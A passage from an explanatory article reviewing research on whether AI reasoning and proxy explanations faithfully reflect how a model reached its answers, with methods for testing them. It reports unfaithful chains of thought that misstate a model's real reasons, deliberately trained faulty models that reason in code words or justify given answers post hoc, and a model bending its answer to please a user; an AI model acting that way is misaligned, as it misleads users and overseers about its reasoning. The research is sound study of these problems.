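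The team had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write reasoning for existing answers to questions that people had asked chatbots. These are the average scores, on a scale where reasoning written without the answer marks the low end and the answer itself, used as the reasoning, marks the high end.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
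| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, in stronger words | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made the text look slightly less anchored, but the stronger wording of that instruction raised trajectory anchoring by 10.9%. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling a person not to think of a white bear. In their account, the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. The scores fit that account but don't test it directly.

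The outline worked better. It labels each step, for example as "plan" or "backtrack", and describes it without values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. This reduced the three kinds of anchoring by 27.6%, 29.8% and 21.9%, but 45% of the texts were still above the team's threshold for trajectory or probabilistic anchoring, compared with 62% for the ordinary instruction.

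The improvement was smaller when two judge models rated how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning (lower is better). The outline lowered the average rating from 3.56 to 3.45 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 4.48 to 4.16 with GPT-5.4. Reasoning from a model that the team had trained to use outlines was rated much lower, at 2.70 and 3.04 respectively.

Reducing anchoring makes sense for the team's purpose of training students, but it doesn't make the text a more faithful explanation of the target. A rationale with no anchoring would show how the model that wrote it might solve the problem, but the target could have solved it differently. Removing the signs of hindsight might even make a false account more convincing.

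### What these texts do to readers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how a second model's summary or rationale affects people who can't easily check an answer. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Participants were randomly split into five equal groups. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw a different type of text: R1's raw chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini's summary of it, DeepSeek V3's argument for the answer, or V3's arguments for and against the answer. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

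| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Raw chain | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw chains and one-sided cases persuade readers without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The raw chain led people to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones, and people who saw it judged answers correctly as often as those who saw the two-sided version.

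The one-sided rationale fits the conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 3.8 percentage points, about four judgements in a group that made roughly 100, so the rise could be due to chance. The two-sided version had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which makes it a promising alternative.

Summaries had little effect overall, but the results varied with how much people said they knew. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, people with summaries judged 79.2% of answers correctly, about the same as people with no explanation (80.0%), and had the lowest false trust, at 21.4%. Among those who thought they could solve the problem given more time, the summary group judged only 51.8% correctly, less than any other group with an explanation. With 25 people per group, these finer breakdowns are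 only suggestive.

The participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of V3's one-sided cases, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw chains. The one-sided cases were rated highest as explanations of R1's answer even though V3 had written them independently of R1's reasoning.

When people found a summary helpful, they accepted the answer 77.3% of the time, compared with 25.0% when they didn't. But their judgements were correct about equally often in both cases (57.0% and 58.3%). Some people may have called a summary helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right, so the summary's helpfulness may not be why they accepted it.

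## How should a proxy's explanation be tested before anyone relies on it?

Palod's experiment showed that readers' impressions can't replace a test. Automatic tests can also mislead, and they are hard to check because nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to compare their results with.

### Trying the tests on models with a known fault

Researchers can get around this by building models whose reasoning has a fault they chose. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this with edited models and scores a metric by how often it ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. For example, if a model says that Rihanna isn't a researcher because she is a singer, the metric should give the lower score to an explanation that cites her album sales.

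Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained faulty versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They used three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the working days between two dates, which a similar model could rarely solve without reasoning. Each version learned one fault from 5,000 examples per puzzle:

- The post-hoc version saw the correct answer in the prompt and wrote reasoning to justify it.
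- The internalised version wrote reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, then gave the right answer.
- The encoded version reasoned in code words, such as "sun" for 1 and "moon" for 2.

The team then removed the reasoning, replaced it with irrelevant reasoning or paraphrased it, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. For removal, the score is

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) ÷ −(log p₁ + log p₀)

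Here p₁ is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and p₀ is the probability without it. The score is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 if the model can't answer without it. As training went on, removing the reasoning revealed the post-hoc version, replacing it with irrelevant reasoning revealed the internalised one, and paraphrasing it revealed the encoded one, though the paraphrasing signal faded later in training on one puzzle.

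The post-hoc result is less impressive than it sounds because the answer was still in the prompt when the team removed the reasoning, so the model only had to copy it. Post-hoc reasoning could be much harder to detect in a model that had settled on the answer by itself. The formula also exaggerates small changes when a model is very confident. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, the score is 0.91. If it lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, which hardly matters, the score is still 0.82.

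A removal test can rank two models in the opposite order from a hint test. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared Qwen3-8B with R1's 14-billion-parameter student on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judge models found that Qwen acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the student in 54.3%. But removing the chain of thought changed Qwen's answers less, so a removal test would rank Qwen as less faithful. They also measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token of the prompt and the reasoning. This measure ranked the models in the same order as the hint test, but with only two models, that would happen by chance half the time.

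Jia and colleagues also explain why no single test of this kind is enough. They want a chain of thought to be sufficient (an observer can work out the answer from it), complete (once you know the chain, the prompt adds no information about the answer) and necessary (changing the chain changes the answer). A chain can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a necessary chain may be incomplete.

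### Matching concepts that barely predict an effect

Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five open models answer questions both directly and after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that were active when the model gave its answer, and measured how closely the features matched between the two runs. Then they removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded the effect:

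Δp = probability of the answer − probability with the shared features removed

A close match suggests that the reasoning uses the same concepts as the direct answer. A large Δp shows that those concepts affect the answer. The two measures were only weakly related. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between an above-median match and an above-median effect was between 0.04 and 0.12, depending on the question set. Across all the models, a close match raised the chance of a large effect only from about 50% to 54%.

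For the Qwen models, part of the reason may be that Δp varied little, since it was typically about 1, the maximum, on easy science questions. That can't explain the result for Gemma-2-2B, whose typical Δp was between 0.10 and 0.52.

The shared features did matter on average. In Qwen3-8B on the science questions, removing them lowered the probability of the answer by 0.94, while removing the same number of other active features lowered it by at most 0.18. But removing the same number of the strongest features also lowered it by 0.94, so the shared features may have mattered mainly because they were strong. These results all come from comparing a model with itself, and matching features in a proxy and its target give even less reason to assume that those features decide the target's answers.

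Wang and colleagues also compared Δp with older tests, using Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic questions. Δp correlated at about 0.10 with tests that cut or damage the chain of thought and at 0.25 with the test that makes a model forget a step. The team expected weak agreement because the tests measure different things. They may be right, but passing one test is then no reason to expect a pass on another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) likewise treats the existing metrics as indirect measures and argues for using several.

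### Why success on hint tests may not carry over

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write chains of thought that help a second model predict their answers to edited questions. In one version, the edit removed a hint from the prompt. In the other, a language model wrote a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". The training improved the score on hints by 35 points and the score on related questions by 2.

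In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had saved for himself, and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion and agreed with her, but didn't say that its answer was based on her opinion. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

The contrast between the two gains is smaller than it looks because they are on different scales. The score for hints combines the share of influenced answers that the second model detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. The score for related questions is plain accuracy. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87%. If hints had changed 16% of the answers, that rise would add 12 points to plain accuracy, which is still far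 more than the 2-point gain on related questions.

Even the 2 points weren't all due to better explanations, because on two of the four question sets the model's answers became easier to predict with or without its reasoning. Training on hints also didn't carry over to related questions, and it barely carried over to hints against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one. A proxy that does well on one kind of hint might therefore explain ordinary answers no better than before.

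Hint tests also become less informative as models follow hints less often, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. The usual score counts only answers that switch to the hinted option. Suppose a team asks 1,000 questions with hints. If 300 answers switch, the team can estimate how often the model mentions the hint to within about 6 percentage points. If only 10 switch, the margin is about 30 points. And if 5 of those 10 would have switched by chance, the hint did not influence half the answers being scored. A model that ignores every hint gets no score, although it might still misreport its reasons for ordinary answers.

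Hints still change some models' answers. Some of the hints that Hase and Potts used changed 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers on MMLU. But Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A proxy should therefore be tested on the kind of input that people will want it to explain.

### Turning an explanation into predictions

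Suppose we apply such a test to the loan example, where the bank's model, the target, decides by postcode and the stand-in decides by income. Both refuse a low-income applicant from the south, and the stand-in's explanation is that she earns too little.

The investigator should first check that the two models give the same answers on the original inputs, running each model several times because its answers can vary. If they disagree, the proxy is explaining an answer that the target didn't give. The screening test for word scores also requires this agreement. The investigator should still keep any disagreements for later, because they can reveal that the models use different rules. An outside explainer doesn't need this check because it starts from the target's answer.

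Next, the investigator should turn the explanation into predictions and write them down before running anything, because a vague reason is easy to stretch to fit any result. "She earns too little" implies that the bank would approve her if she earned more, and would still refuse her if she moved north. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes building the edited prompt from the factors described as decisive in a chain of thought. This can reveal that a cited factor didn't affect the decision. To find a factor that the explanation omitted, the investigator also has to edit details it doesn't mention, such as the postcode.

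### Choosing edits that separate rival explanations

An edit is useful only if rival explanations predict different results. For the applicant from the south, the two rules predict:

| Edit | If income decides | If postcode decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lower her income further | Refused | Refused |
| Raise her income | Approved | Refused |
| Move her north | Refused | Approved |
| Raise her income and move her north | Approved | Approved |

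The first and last edits would support either explanation, so a test made up only of them would give the stand-in a perfect score. The middle two separate the explanations. The bank will refuse her both times if it requires both a high income and a northern postcode, and approve her both times if either one is enough. These two edits can therefore distinguish all four rules that fit the ordinary applicants.

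Real prompts have more possible causes, and Mayne and colleagues describe three mistakes in choosing edits. Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. Inserting random words or rewriting freely can produce inputs that make no sense. An edited prompt that differs too much from the original tests the model's knowledge instead of how it reached its answer. For example, a model might answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which isn't in the explanation.

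Karvonen and colleagues worry about the opposite of the first problem. They filter out edits that change several things at once, because the result wouldn't show which change mattered. A test should include some single changes, which are better for identifying a cause, and some combined changes, which are better for finding out how causes interact. The team also filters out unstable behaviour, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording, because no explanation could be expected to predict it.

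The person or model making the predictions might also succeed by answering the edited question sensibly, without using the explanation. To prevent this, Hase and Potts kept only related questions on which the target and the predicting model gave different answers. This makes the test more demanding, but the resulting accuracy applies to hard cases, not everyday ones.

### Running the edits on both models

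If the investigator runs the edits only on the stand-in, the explanation looks perfect. Raising the applicant's income gets her approved and moving her north doesn't, just as it implied. On the target, both predictions fail. Running the edits on both models also helps to show where an explanation went wrong:

- If the predictions hold for the stand-in but not for the target, the explanation describes the stand-in correctly and link two has failed.
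- If they fail for the stand-in, link one has failed, whatever happens with the target.
- If they fail for the stand-in but hold for the target, the explanation is right about the target for some reason other than the stand-in's behaviour. The investigator has no reason to expect that luck to continue.

For outside explainers and activation readers, only the result on the target matters.

### Comparing the explanation with others

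A high share of correct predictions may have little to do with the explanation. The edited questions might be easy to predict, or any sensible text might make the predictor more careful. The investigator therefore needs comparisons. Suppose a predictor makes 1,000 predictions about a target under each of four conditions. These are invented figures, and the gain is the share of errors removed, as in the earlier comparison of models' explanations:

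| What the predictor sees | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | – |
| A shuffled explanation | 73% | 0.10 |
| The proxy's explanation | 76% | 0.20 |
| The target's own explanation | 79% | 0.30 |

With no explanation, the predictor makes 300 errors. With the proxy's explanation, it makes 60 fewer, so the gain is 60 ÷ 300 = 0.20.

A shuffled explanation is one that the proxy wrote for a different question with the same answer, so it has the same style and length but gives reasons for another case. Here it accounts for 3 of the 6 points that the proxy's explanation adds, so only the other 3 depend on what the proxy wrote about this particular case. The target's own explanation adds 6 points over the shuffled one. The proxy's explanation therefore offers half of the target's case-specific benefit, though it seems to offer two thirds (0.20 against 0.30) when both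 are compared with no explanation.

The target's own explanation is a practical standard for judging the proxy's, although it can be unfaithful too. If the target's explanation is better and costs no more to get, the investigator has little reason to use the proxy. If the proxy's explanation is better, it is more useful for prediction, but it may still give the wrong reasons.

Whether a 3-point advantage is real depends on how many predictions changed in each direction. Suppose the proxy's explanation, compared with the shuffled one, corrected 60 predictions and spoiled 30. The net gain of 30 would have a margin of error of about 19, so it is probably not due to chance. If the explanation corrected 150 and spoiled 120, the net gain would be the same, but the margin of error would be about 32, so chance could account for it.

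A low gain can also have more than one cause. Hong and Roth point out that explanations can add little when people already predict most answers without them. The target may also give different answers to the same input, and Mayne and colleagues estimate that this limits the possible gain to 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. Running the target several times on each edited input shows how much of the remaining error was unavoidable.

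Finally, the investigator should check the results for each detail that differs between cases, as well as the average. A proxy with a respectable overall gain could still fail whenever one particular detail changes. In Mayne and colleagues' breast cancer questions, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the two cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. A difference in the tumour's degree of malignancy, which influenced the models' answers most, had no such effect.

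### Changing the supposed cause inside the model

A proxy that passes these tests helps people predict how the target responds to edits like those tested. Its explanation may still describe the wrong process, since two models can behave alike but work differently inside, as He's two tiny networks do.

If investigators can access the target model's internals, they can change the supposed cause directly. In the loan example, they would find the activations that represent income in the bank's model, replace them with those of a high earner and check whether the refusal becomes an approval. If it doesn't, but replacing the postcode activations does reverse the decision, the income explanation is wrong. Investigators should also make equally large changes in unrelated directions, since random changes also altered some answers in Cox's steering experiments.

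Doing this only in the stand-in would show only how the stand-in works. To test link two, the investigator has to make corresponding changes in both models and check whether they have the same effects. A match supports only the steps the investigator changed, so the two models could still differ in how they work out the income or how they use it later.

These are the tests, with the link that each one checks and the access it needs:

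| Test | What it checks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers to the original inputs | Whether the proxy is explaining the right answer; neither link | Answers from both models |
| Remove or damage the proxy's reasoning | Part of link one: whether the answer depends on the text | Control over the proxy's chain of thought |
| Run the predicted edits on the proxy | Link one, as far as behaviour can show it | The proxy's answers |
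| Run the same edits on the target | The claim about the target; for a stand-in or student, both links together | The target's answers |
| Compare with no explanation, a shuffled one and the target's own | Whether the proxy's particular reasons add anything | The target's answers and explanations |
| Change the supposed cause inside the proxy | Link one | The proxy's activations |
| Make corresponding changes inside both models | Link two, for the steps changed | Both models' activations |

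Customers of a closed model can run every test except the last, so they can check an explanation's predictions but can't test link two directly.

### Why use a proxy if the target is available?

Checking an explanation's predictions means running edited inputs on the target, and anyone who can do that could skip the proxy and report the results. For a single decision, that is often better. The bank could find out why it refused the applicant by resubmitting her application with a different postcode. The agent-run investigations behind the CHIVE dataset cost only about $1 to $2 each.

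A proxy can be useful if it suggests causes that nobody had thought of, which the investigator can then test on the target. It can also save money if the investigator tests it on a sample and then uses it for thousands of similar inputs. The sample results give an average error rate for the rest, but they don't show which of the later explanations are wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that explanations are needed most where nobody can check them, so methods have to be tested first on cases that can be checked. These tests are better for rejecting a method than for approving one. A proxy that can't identify the cause of a refusal when that cause is a postcode stated in the prompt is unlikely to do better with a hidden motive. But a proxy that does identify the postcode may have succeeded because it was visible, and it loses that advantage in the cases where no one can check its explanation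 by editing the prompt.
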